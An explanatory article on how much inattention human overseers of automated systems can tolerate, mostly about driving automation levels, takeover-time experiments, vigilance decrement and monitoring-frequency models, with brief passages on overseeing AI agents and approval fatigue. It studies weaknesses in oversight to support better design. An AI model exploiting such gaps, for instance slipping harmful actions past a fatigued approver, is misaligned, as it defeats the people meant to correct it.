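# How much inattention a human overseer of an AI system can be permitted

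## What a human overseer of an automated system is asked to do

In human oversight of an automated system, a machine acts on its own while a person, the *overseer*, remains responsible for catching and correcting its mistakes, whether by noticing them or by being alerted to them. The overseer may be a driver in a self-steering car, an operator in a control room, or a programmer running an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what such a system does. The *vigilance duty* is what the overseer must attend to and how continuously, and it varies a great deal between systems.

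BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* describes two driving systems that a German buyer of a BMW 7 Series could have in the same car in 2024, each requiring a very different level of attention from the driver. The Highway Assistant steers and controls speed at up to 130 km/h on motorways. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road, and so may not look at a phone. The Personal Pilot L3 works only up to 60 km/h, typically in traffic jams. While it is on, the driver may read, write messages or stream a film, provided they can take back control within a few seconds of a prompt. In a jam moving at 40 km/h, what the driver may do therefore depends on which system is on.

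BMW has since withdrawn the film-watching option by dropping Personal Pilot with the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes-Benz paused a similar system, which worked at up to 95 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Other makers are still developing such systems. GM plans to introduce an eyes-off system (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*), and Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in Hefei (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). BMW's stated reasons were commercial, so its withdrawal is no evidence either way about whether its customers could take over safely.

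### Who watches the road

The "L3" in BMW's product name means Level 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving into steering, speed control, watching for and responding to objects and events, and the fallback, which is the response when the system cannot continue.

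At Level 2, *partial automation*, the car steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE standard, describes the driver's role up to this level: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." At Level 3, *conditional automation*, the car also watches the road, within set limits such as a maximum speed, and the human provides the fallback. At Levels 4 and 5, the car also provides the fallback, and anyone on board is a passenger. An early chart, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, drew its main line between Levels 2 and 3, according to whether the human or the system monitors the driving environment.

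A Level 3 driver needs receptivity, which SAE defines as the ability to reliably turn one's attention to a stimulus. The standard's example is a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it. Receptivity also covers some failures that trigger no alert. SAE expects the Level 3 driver to feel and respond to a burst tyre that pulls the car hard to the left, but not to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

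SAE assigns levels by what the manufacturer intends, and no test can establish them. The level describes the role the designer has given the human, so a Level 3 driver who has improperly fallen asleep is still the "fallback-ready user" under the standard, despite not being ready to take over. The level doesn't establish whether a person can fill that role, which is an empirical question, or whether the law lets a driver stop watching.

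### Four grades of duty

SAE's scale covers only road vehicles and has no level for checking on a system from time to time, a common duty elsewhere. Four grades are enough to cover both cars and other systems. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the machine.

| Duty of the overseer | Example | Does the machine detect its own failures? | Does it give warning? | Can it make itself safe? |
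|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch continuously | Level 2 driver | Not reliably | Sometimes | Not reliably |
| Check at intervals | Programmer who looks over an AI agent's work every so often | Not reliably | Sometimes | Not necessarily, but harm must be slow or reversible |
| Be ready to respond when called | Level 3 driver | Yes, with few exceptions | Yes, and early enough for a person to take over | In some situations |
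| No duty until contacted | Remote assistant to a Level 4 car | Yes | It asks for help when it cannot proceed | Yes |

Continuous watching assumes the least, but it still allows glances away from the road. SAE notes that people driving ordinary cars sample the road well enough while they tune a radio or read signs. The line between continuous watching and checking at intervals is therefore less sharp than it looks, and equipment can blur it further. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Ford's hands-free Level 2 system after two fatal crashes in 2024. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the owner's manual makes drivers responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. But the car's *driver monitoring system*, a camera that estimates where the driver is looking, counted distraction only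 after more than five unbroken seconds of looking away, so a driver could check the road only at intervals without being counted as distracted.

If the overseer's duty is to check at intervals, whether that is enough depends on how fast things go wrong. The system does not need to detect its own errors, as long as nothing irreversible happens between checks. A slow chemical process can meet that condition, as can a program that edits a spare copy of some files, but a car at motorway speed cannot.

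When the human only has to be ready to respond, the machine becomes responsible for recognising that it is failing or reaching its limits, alerting the human, and continuing to operate while the human gets ready. SAE gives that last period as "at least several seconds" without specifying an exact number. A Level 3 car may be able to park itself where there is a clear hard shoulder, but the standard does not require it to do so everywhere.

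Some overseers have no duty until the system contacts them, which it does only when it is stuck. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car does all the driving. If the assistant is slow to answer, the usual result is a delay.

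### Failures, warnings and time

The overseer's task depends on which failures the machine can detect. A *silent failure* is one that the machine does not detect, so it gives no warning. In the two crashes that the NTSB investigated, Fords travelling at more than 70 mph hit vehicles stopped in their lane, and neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered beforehand. No part had to break for this to happen. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake signs and bridge supports for stopped cars. The separate emergency braking system needed a high level of confidence to act, which Ford told investigators it would not expect such systems to reach in conditions like these.

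When a Level 3 car detects a problem, it issues a *takeover request*, the signal that the human must resume control. UN vehicle rules call this a "transition demand". The *time budget* runs from the start of the warning, or of the hazard if there is no warning, until it is too late to act. *Takeover time* runs from the same start to the human's first intervention, such as braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, break the takeover into stages: the driver perceives the signal, makes sense of it, chooses a response, returns hands and feet to the controls, and acts. Safety requires a takeover time shorter than the time budget, but this does not guarantee safety, because takeover time ends at the first intervention even if that intervention is wrong.

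If nobody responds, the machine may attempt a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, an action that brings it to a safer state. For a car, this usually means stopping. In SAE's Level 4 example, the car switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A Level 3 car whose driver ignores the request may stop in its lane, which SAE classes separately as a "failure mitigation strategy". BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* promises a "controlled standstill" in that case. Both Fords hit a stationary car in a live motorway lane, so stopping there can create a new danger even as it removes another.

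### Kinds of inattention

"Not paying attention" covers several conditions, and they interfere with different stages of taking over.

An overseer who is looking away misses visual cues but can still hear a chime. One whose hands are occupied may hear and understand the chime at once but lose time putting down a laptop. Mind-wandering is harder for an observer to detect, because the person may be looking straight at the road while taking in little of it. A sleeping overseer is not receptive to warnings. One who is drunk, drugged or ill may notice the warning but respond late or badly, and one who is absent is not at the controls at all.

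An overseer can watch a system continuously without sitting at its controls. SAE describes a Level 2 parking system whose driver stands outside the car, watching it and holding down a button on the key fob. If a dog wanders into the car's path, the driver lets go and the car stops.

A Level 3 driver may look away, take their hands off the wheel and think about something else, but may not sleep, because the system relies on the driver noticing a warning. A Level 2 driver may take their hands off the wheel but is allowed little else. In practice, different kinds of inattention can occur together. The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, together with probable phone use and overreliance on the automation. Ford had designed its camera to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment, so it could not have detected the drinking.

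An overseer can also become inattentive without deciding to. The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches for them. *Automation complacency* means checking a system less than its failure rate warrants, usually after a run of success. The decrement develops during a single watch, whereas complacency can build up over months of trouble-free use and be present from the start of the next trip. Checking a reliable machine less often is a mistake only when the checks fall below what its failure rate warrants, but an overseer who has never seen the machine fail has little to judge that rate by.

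### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that people may be unable to do this job is much older than self-steering cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but still leave him the tasks they could not think how to automate. He then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both tasks harder.

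Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators will not check automatic equipment properly after it has run well for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

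Manual skill decays without use, and an operator who takes over from an automated system needs it just when the process is behaving abnormally. He also needs to know what state the process is in. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information.

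The last difficulty Bainbridge describes would remain even if the overseer were perfectly alert, and it led her to conclude that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task." A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so the overseer cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the overseer has no sound basis for judging that either.

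She recommended that a system shut itself down where shutdown is simple and cheap, and that operators get regular practice, either hands-on or in a simulator. She also wanted machines to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She accepted only a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

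*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens. A driver in traffic has more to look at, so the limit does not carry over directly to driving, and experiments on noticing a failure without a warning are more relevant there. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three domains, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, contending that prolonged use of them erodes the skills and awareness needed to oversee them.

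### When oversight is more than nominal

Oversight is meaningful if the overseer can notice a failure or be warned of it, understand what is wrong, and act while action can still prevent the harm. If any of these is missing, the oversight is nominal, however attentive the person looks. The European Union's AI Act requires much the same abilities. Mitchell and colleagues summarise it as requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene and override, but they object that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this at each decision.

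Whether a person can provide meaningful oversight can differ from one failure to the next, even on the same trip. A Level 3 driver watching a film can provide it at roadworks that the car warns of in good time, but not when the car fails to recognise an obstacle. A Level 2 driver who is watching the road and paying attention has a chance in both cases if the hazard is visible early enough.

Users who oversee AI agents often don't understand what they are approving. Many agents ask the user's permission before they act, so the user gets a notice and can refuse. But after a long series of requests, people stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. A user can then approve a harmful action along with the rest, despite looking at the screen and having time to refuse.

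## Calculating how long an overseer can look away

An overseer who looks away can still prevent harm if three periods fit inside the time budget:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time budget

The takeover time is the sum of the three periods, and looking away lengthens the first. A driver who looks down just before a hazard appears cannot see it until they look up again. The longest safe glance away is therefore the time budget minus the time needed to understand the hazard and act.

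Suppose a car is travelling at 75 mph, or 33.5 metres per second, when a stopped lorry comes into view 250 metres ahead. With firm braking (7 metres per second squared) the car needs about 80 metres to stop, so the driver has 170 metres, or about five seconds, in which to start braking. If the driver takes a second to realise that the lorry is stationary and half a second to reach the brake, they can look away for about three and a half seconds and still stop in time. A five-second glance would use up about 168 of the 170 metres, but Ford's camera would not have counted it as distraction.

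A driver has much more time to start braking at low speed, because the car takes longer to reach the hazard and needs less room to stop. At 40 km/h, in the kind of traffic jam where BMW let drivers watch films, the driver would have nearly 22 seconds with the same lorry ahead.

A warning helps a driver notice sooner that they need to take over, but a driver who has been reading may then need longer to understand the situation. Takeover times measured in experiments also vary widely, so a time budget just long enough for the average driver is too short for many others.

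### How often to look

The lorry example assumes a single hazard that appears at the worst moment. Overseers usually don't know when a hazard will arise, so they need a rule for how often to look. In the 1960s, the engineering psychologist John Senders took one from signal processing. According to the sampling theorem, an observer must sample a fluctuating signal at least twice in each cycle of its fastest fluctuation to follow it. If the needle on a dial takes four seconds to complete its fastest swing back and forth, the observer must look at least every two seconds.

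In Senders's first experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a threshold. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students looked more often at the faster needles. They added 2.44 looks per second for every extra cycle per second of needle movement, close to the two that the theorem requires. The fit was much worse in Senders's further experiments with six dials, where viewers added only 0.61 looks per cycle.

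Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 people and a modern eye tracker, and their results closely matched the second set. On Senders's fitted line, observers look at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest about half as often. The 86 participants pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time, even though they had no other task.

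They also didn't look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a needle near its threshold as at one 45 degrees away, and they also looked more at fast-moving needles. This is sensible if trouble builds up visibly, but it doesn't help with a failure that gives no sign beforehand. People followed the theorem more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than when they were at the edges, which suggests that people look less often at things that take more effort to look at.

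Moray (1980) reports in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a review of research on supervising automatic systems, that people follow the theorem more closely with practice. A beginner may check the dials in clockwise order. After several hours, observers match how often they look at each dial to the speed of its needle, apparently without being aware of it. They can learn this because the needles move constantly, whereas a machine that almost never fails gives its overseer no comparable practice.

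The sampling theorem is about following a signal, and it ignores the downsides of looking and of missing a change. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, accounted for both. His procedure finds the wait between samples that gives the greatest net benefit. Before each possible look, the supervisor considers everything the look might reveal, estimates how much better the resulting decisions would be on average, and compares that gain with the downside of looking. Moray pointed out that working out the best interval and tracking when it ends is a second task that adds to the supervisor's load.

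People do not reliably find the best interval between looks. In an experiment reported in *Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972), participants predicted a fluctuating signal and were penalized each time they sampled it. They tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. So people can look too often as well as too seldom, although these participants were actively making predictions, which is a different job from watching a machine that seldom needs help.

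### A look-or-never model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the burden of looking and the harm from missed failures interact. An overseer looks at a machine every T hours, and each look imposes a burden of c in effort and interruption. Failures begin at random, at a rate of r per hour. A failure causes harm H unless the overseer corrects it within W hours.

If the looks are at least W hours apart, the overseer catches only those failures that begin within the last W hours before a look. That is a fraction W/T of them, so the average cost per hour is:

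c/T + rH(1 − W/T)

The same expression can be written as rH + (c − rHW)/T. The first part, rH, is the expected harm per hour if nobody ever looks. The second part shows whether looking helps. If c is less than rHW, each look prevents more harm than c, so looking more often helps until the looks are W apart. At that point the overseer catches every failure, and further looks are wasted. If c is greater than rHW, each look prevents less harm than c, so the best policy is never to look, rather than to look at some longer interval.

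Let W be 10 seconds and H be $10 million, roughly the cost of a fatal crash. A look is worth up to about $28 if the system fails once per 1,000 hours, and up to about 3 cents if it fails once per million hours. If the overseer's time is worth $20 an hour and a look takes one second, the look costs about half a cent. The overseer should then keep looking every 10 seconds until failures become rarer than one per 5 million hours.

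Half a cent is too low a value of c for someone doing anything else, because a glance every 10 seconds would ruin most other activities. The effort of returning to a book or an email each time is part of c. The person who decides whether to look may also count only part of H. Other road users bear much of the harm from a crash, so a driver who considers only their own losses will stop looking sooner than others would want.

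A longer window for undoing mistakes makes each check more valuable and reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake once in 100 hours that will cost $1,000 unless somebody undoes it within an hour. A check is then worth up to $10, and one an hour is enough. If the overseer had only a minute to undo the mistake, each check would be worth about 17 cents, and 60 would be needed every hour. Designers can reduce how closely an agent must be watched by making its errors easier to reverse, even if the errors are just as frequent.

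The sharp choice between looking every W seconds and never looking depends on every failure allowing the same window. Suppose instead that half the failures have a 4-second window and half have a 20-second window, with one failure per 1,000 hours and the same $10 million harm. The overseer should then look every 4 seconds if a look costs less than about $5.60, every 20 seconds if it costs between $5.60 and about $33, and never if it costs more. In the middle range, the overseer accepts missing most of the failures with a 4-second window. With a wide spread of windows, the best interval lengthens gradually as looks become more expensive or failures become rarer.

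The result is also less clear-cut if a look can miss a failure. Suppose each look in the 10-second window example has an 80% chance of revealing a failure already under way. At one failure per 1,000 hours, the most that a look can be worth then falls from about $28 to about $22. But a second look within each window is now worth up to about $4.40, because it may catch what the first one missed, raising the share of failures caught from 80% to 96%. This assumes that the two looks fail independently, which may be too generous if the driver has misunderstood the scene and sees what they expect both times.

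### What counts as complacency

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can diagnose automation complacency without first working out how much checking the machine warrants. In a passage quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*, they object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. An operator who looks at the best possible rate will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. In the example with two windows, an overseer who correctly looks every 20 seconds will miss most of the failures that allow only four seconds.

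*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) applied this standard to existing data from a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks, one of them automated. Its model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and implied that participants should check the automation equally often whether or not it was reliable. The look-or-never model gives the same result as long as looking is worthwhile, because the best interval depends on W and not on r.

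Participants whose automation was consistently very reliable monitored it less efficiently than the model recommended, but their monitoring improved over the course of the experiment. Complacency should have made it worse as trust built up, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the pattern. Their result shows that poor monitoring can have other causes, but it doesn't show that complacency never occurs.

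### Why a better machine can help less than expected

The calculation so far assumes that the overseer's chance of spotting a failure does not depend on how often failures happen. The rate of harm is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the overseer misses, so if people become worse at spotting failures as failures become rarer, part of the benefit of a more reliable machine is lost.

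Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 hours and its driver misses 10% of the failures, resulting in one harm every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, so that it fails once every 10,000 hours, but the driver now pays less attention and misses 60% of the failures. Harm now occurs about once every 16,700 hours, so the car and driver together are only 1.7 times as safe as before. If the driver had stayed as alert, harm would have fallen to once every 100,000 hours.

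Making the car more reliable can even make the combination of car and driver more dangerous. A very attentive driver who misses only 2% of failures in the first car suffers one harm every 50,000 hours. If the same driver misses 30% of failures in the better car, harm occurs about every 33,000 hours. A tenfold gain in reliability makes harm more frequent only if the miss rate rises more than tenfold, which is possible only if it starts below 10%. These percentages are invented, and only experiments can show how much miss rates actually change.

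Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads face this problem because they rely on a test driver to catch the car's mistakes. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) treats the car and its test driver as a single system. Part of that system's failure rate is the car's failure rate multiplied by the fraction of those failures that the driver doesn't deal with. Koopman and Osyk argue that the driver's job gets harder as the car gets better.

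A supervised self-driving car can be dangerous when it fails too often to be safe alone but too seldom to keep its driver alert. A car that makes a mistake every few minutes keeps its driver's attention, and one that is almost as safe as a human driver needs little help. Relaxing supervision as the car improves would be a mistake in the range between them. Koopman and Osyk therefore want a testing company to show that its drivers are alert, able to respond in time and adequate at handling failures, and that a human can supervise the car given its pattern of failures. Their curves illustrating the argument are hypothetical, so they show how a dangerous middle range could arise but not at what failure rate it begins or ends.

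The calculation applies most directly to silent failures, so warning drivers of them in time can improve safety more than reducing the frequency of all failures equally.

### One overseer and several machines

Robotics researchers have approached the same question by asking how many machines one person can manage. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) observe that a robot usually becomes less effective the longer its operator ignores it. *Neglect time* is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In their simplest example, a robot travels in the direction the operator chose until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits.

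Neglect time starts when the human last attended to the robot, whereas the window W in the earlier model starts when something goes wrong. A longer neglect time does not always mean a better robot. A robot that moves at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time doubles although it gets less done.

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time and interaction time, which is how long the person must spend on a robot each time it needs attention:

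fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If a robot needs two minutes of instruction and then works for eight minutes by itself, one person can operate five robots (a fan-out of five). The driver of an ordinary car can neglect it for almost no time, so the fan-out is one. A person operating only one of these robots would be free for eight minutes in every ten, or 80% of the time. Researchers can estimate free time by giving the operator a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measuring how much of it they complete.

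The "1" in the formula stands for the robot that is receiving instructions, and it should be included only if that robot keeps working while receiving them. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) contrast a car, which moves nearly all the time its driver is steering, with a factory robot, which does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for days or months. If the robots in the example stood idle while receiving instructions, only four would be working at any moment.

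Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots and found neglect time hard to measure in advance. They first timed how long a robot could run before it got stuck, but users left the robots alone for much less time than this. Users could see a dead end coming and redirected the robot early, and they often did not trust it to solve small problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can run unaided from the time its operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the operator's judgement affects how much of that time the operator uses. In the 2025 study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage.

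Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two steps take longer in a larger group. Moray reports that people can generally keep track of no more than three items when they have to keep updating them in memory. An operator with ten robots will therefore often have to work out a robot's situation again from scratch.

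The formula also assumes that the robots ask for help one at a time. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, had already suggested that if a person can attend to only one thing at a time, demands on their attention can be treated as a queue. Queueing theory then gives the chance that two demands will coincide.

Suppose a self-driving car needs one minute of help after every 19 minutes of driving. The formula gives a fan-out of 20. But if ten cars call at random, then at least 37% of the time, a car that asks for help will find another car already in need. With 20 cars, the figure is at least 62%. Queues raise both figures, because waiting cars add to the number in need. Calls may also cluster when something, such as a storm or a closed road, affects every car in the area.

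Whether this matters depends on what happens to a car while it waits. If the car has stopped somewhere safe, the wait only delays its passengers and perhaps other traffic. If it is still moving and needs an answer within 10 seconds, even two cars may be too many for one person. When one car called, the overseer would be busy with the other about 5% of the time, and since a call lasts a minute, most of those answers would come too late.

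## Experiments on taking over after a warning

Researchers have mostly used driving simulators to measure how long people need to take over, and their experiments nearly always follow the same steps. A participant sits at the wheel while the automation drives, and does a secondary task such as reading, texting or playing a game. The system then issues a takeover request, usually because of a hazard ahead. The researchers record when the participant looks at the road, puts their hands on the wheel, and first brakes or steers. Many also record how well the participant drives afterwards.

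### Five seconds or seven

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) tested 32 BMW employees in a company simulator. The automation drove on a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while the participants did a visual search task on a handheld tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and that they did not need to monitor it unless it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon appeared, five or seven seconds before the participant's car would hit the wreck.

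With five seconds of warning, participants first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With seven seconds, they braked after 3.10 seconds and steered after 3.65. Drivers who braked therefore used about one of the two extra seconds before touching the pedal and had about one more second to avoid the crash.

Participants acted within the time budget, but they did not drive well. A separate group drove the same route manually and came upon the same crash without any warning. Peak acceleration, which shows how violently a driver brakes or swerves, was more than twice as high as in this manual group among participants given five seconds' warning, and three times as high among those given seven. Three people in the five-second group were so overwhelmed that they stopped or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. In both automated groups,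 fewer than half of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. Gold and colleagues had left the middle lane empty, but on a real motorway there could have been a car in the blind spot.

### What changes takeover time

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and got 520 mean takeover times. These averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds because participants faced very different demands. Those who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while the longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which situations researchers chose to test.

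Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the experimenter changes one condition and keeps the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences across studies:

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget, against a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device, against none | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no task | +1.19 s (few studies) |
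| Traffic around the car, against none | +0.49 s (few studies) |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate, against one they could not | −0.54 s (few studies) |
| Takeover request, against no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, against a visual warning alone | −1.41 s (few studies) |

Each row marked "few studies" is based on five or fewer studies, and no row is based on more than 17. The handheld result is among the best supported, because Zhang and colleagues also found it when they compared different studies and when they fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. They concluded that drivers should not be allowed to do handheld tasks where takeovers can be urgent.

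### Why drivers with more time take longer

Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer warning. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from their motivation to do so. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel, so takeover time measures more than how fast people can react.

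Drivers take longer still when there is no hazard. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the system asked them to take over in ordinary motorway driving. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance* (Jarosch, Gold and colleagues) gives their median takeover time as 4.6 seconds without the reading and 6.1 seconds with it. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2018) reports that removing time pressure delayed takeover by a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the task.

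Some of the effect comes from how researchers calculate the averages. With a five-second budget, nobody can record a takeover time of eight seconds, because the car reaches the hazard first. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means leave out participants who did not react at all. The averages for short budgets therefore omit the slowest people and make takeovers look faster than they are.

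Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more warning, but estimates of how much more slowly vary. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), a simulator study with warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds, cites earlier evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time. At that rate, each extra second of warning still leaves the driver at least 0.7 seconds more after taking over. The effect may also level off. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, lists an experiment in which mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second warning to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second warning, then fell to 3.08 seconds with a 15-second warning.

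*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, conflicts with Zhang and colleagues on urgency. It estimates that urgent requests lengthen takeover time by 37% and that each extra second of time budget lengthens it by only 1.8%. These estimates come from a regression across studies that differed in many other ways, so the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues within single experiments are better evidence on this point.

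The same meta-analysis links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. People react fastest when a crash is already close, so this link does not show that reacting quickly causes crashes. Still, a car maker cannot show that its takeovers are safe by showing that they are fast. Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should focus less on making drivers react faster and more on giving them enough time, for instance with longer-range sensors. At 120 km/h, each extra second of warning requires the car to detect the hazard 33 metres further away.

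### What the driver was doing

Having their hands full delays drivers more consistently than any other feature of a task. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment on real roads in which drivers reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, while drivers playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5 seconds. Both tasks probably required similar concentration, so the difference likely comes from having to put the magazine down. Drivers who had turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds. Full hands delay steering more than braking, since the foot is still free to brake.

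Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, compared how types of non-driving task affected takeover time across experiments on Level 3 automation. Having to put something away lengthened takeover time by 0.63 standard deviations, or roughly 0.9 seconds if the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. Doing an active task instead of monitoring the car added 0.66 standard deviations, and doing a visual task instead of a non-visual one added 0.33.

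Looking at a screen can worsen a takeover without delaying it. In one experiment reviewed by Jarosch and colleagues, drivers who watched a video or read news on a built-in display took over as quickly as drivers without a task, but steered less well. Looking away is much more dangerous if the warning is only visual. In another experiment, late detection of visual warnings raised the 95th percentile of reaction times from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds, so one driver in 20 took more than 20.1 seconds to react.

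Results on mental effort are mixed. In one study, a game of twenty questions had no clear effect on takeovers. In another, drivers on the phone braked sooner than drivers with nothing to do. A demanding conversation takes attention away from the road, but it may also keep the driver alert. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, found that takeover times were longer when a task combined looking with thinking, and longer still when it also used the hands.

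Researchers disagree about whether drivers take over better when the task they were doing resembles driving. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 51 experiments and found that tasks impair takeovers most when they need the same resources as driving, such as the eyes. But Shi and Bengler found that takeovers are slower after tasks that need different kinds of thinking from driving. Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, found the same pattern in a real car. Her participants believed the car was driving itself, but a second driver was controlling it from the back.

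Both findings can be true. Tetris and driving both require a person to track shapes in space, which may make it easier to switch between them. But Tetris also occupies the eyes, whereas someone listening to music can watch the road even before the warning. In Shi and Bengler's analysis, mental similarity between the task and driving had an effect of only 0.1 standard deviations, much smaller than the effect of having something to put away. A rule about which tasks to permit should therefore start with whether the driver's hands are free.

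### Closed eyes and sleep

Closing the eyes added 1.19 seconds to takeover time in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. This is a poor guide to how long a sleeping driver needs, because someone resting with their eyes shut can open them as soon as a chime sounds, while a sleeper has to wake up first. People are also often slow and confused for some minutes after waking, a state known as sleep inertia.

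Zhang and colleagues could not estimate the effect of drowsiness, because few of the papers recorded how drowsy the drivers were. They note that a very rare, extreme delay, such as when a driver is asleep at the wheel, could cause a crash while barely changing the average. Their results therefore do not support letting a Level 3 driver sleep.

### After the first touch

Drivers can take much longer to regain full control than to make their first intervention. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in a simulator either at regular intervals or after drivers had been looking away from the road for some time. They estimated that drivers took about 15 seconds to resume control. According to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, drivers in this experiment needed 35 to 40 seconds at 70 mph, which is more than a kilometre of driving,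 before their steering was stable.

Unstable steering does not usually cause a crash, and a driver on an empty road may have plenty of room for it. It matters more when the driver has to take over because of a narrow lane through roadworks or a bend in heavy traffic. Venturer also describes an earlier simulator study in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than manual drivers, because they knew less about what was happening around them.

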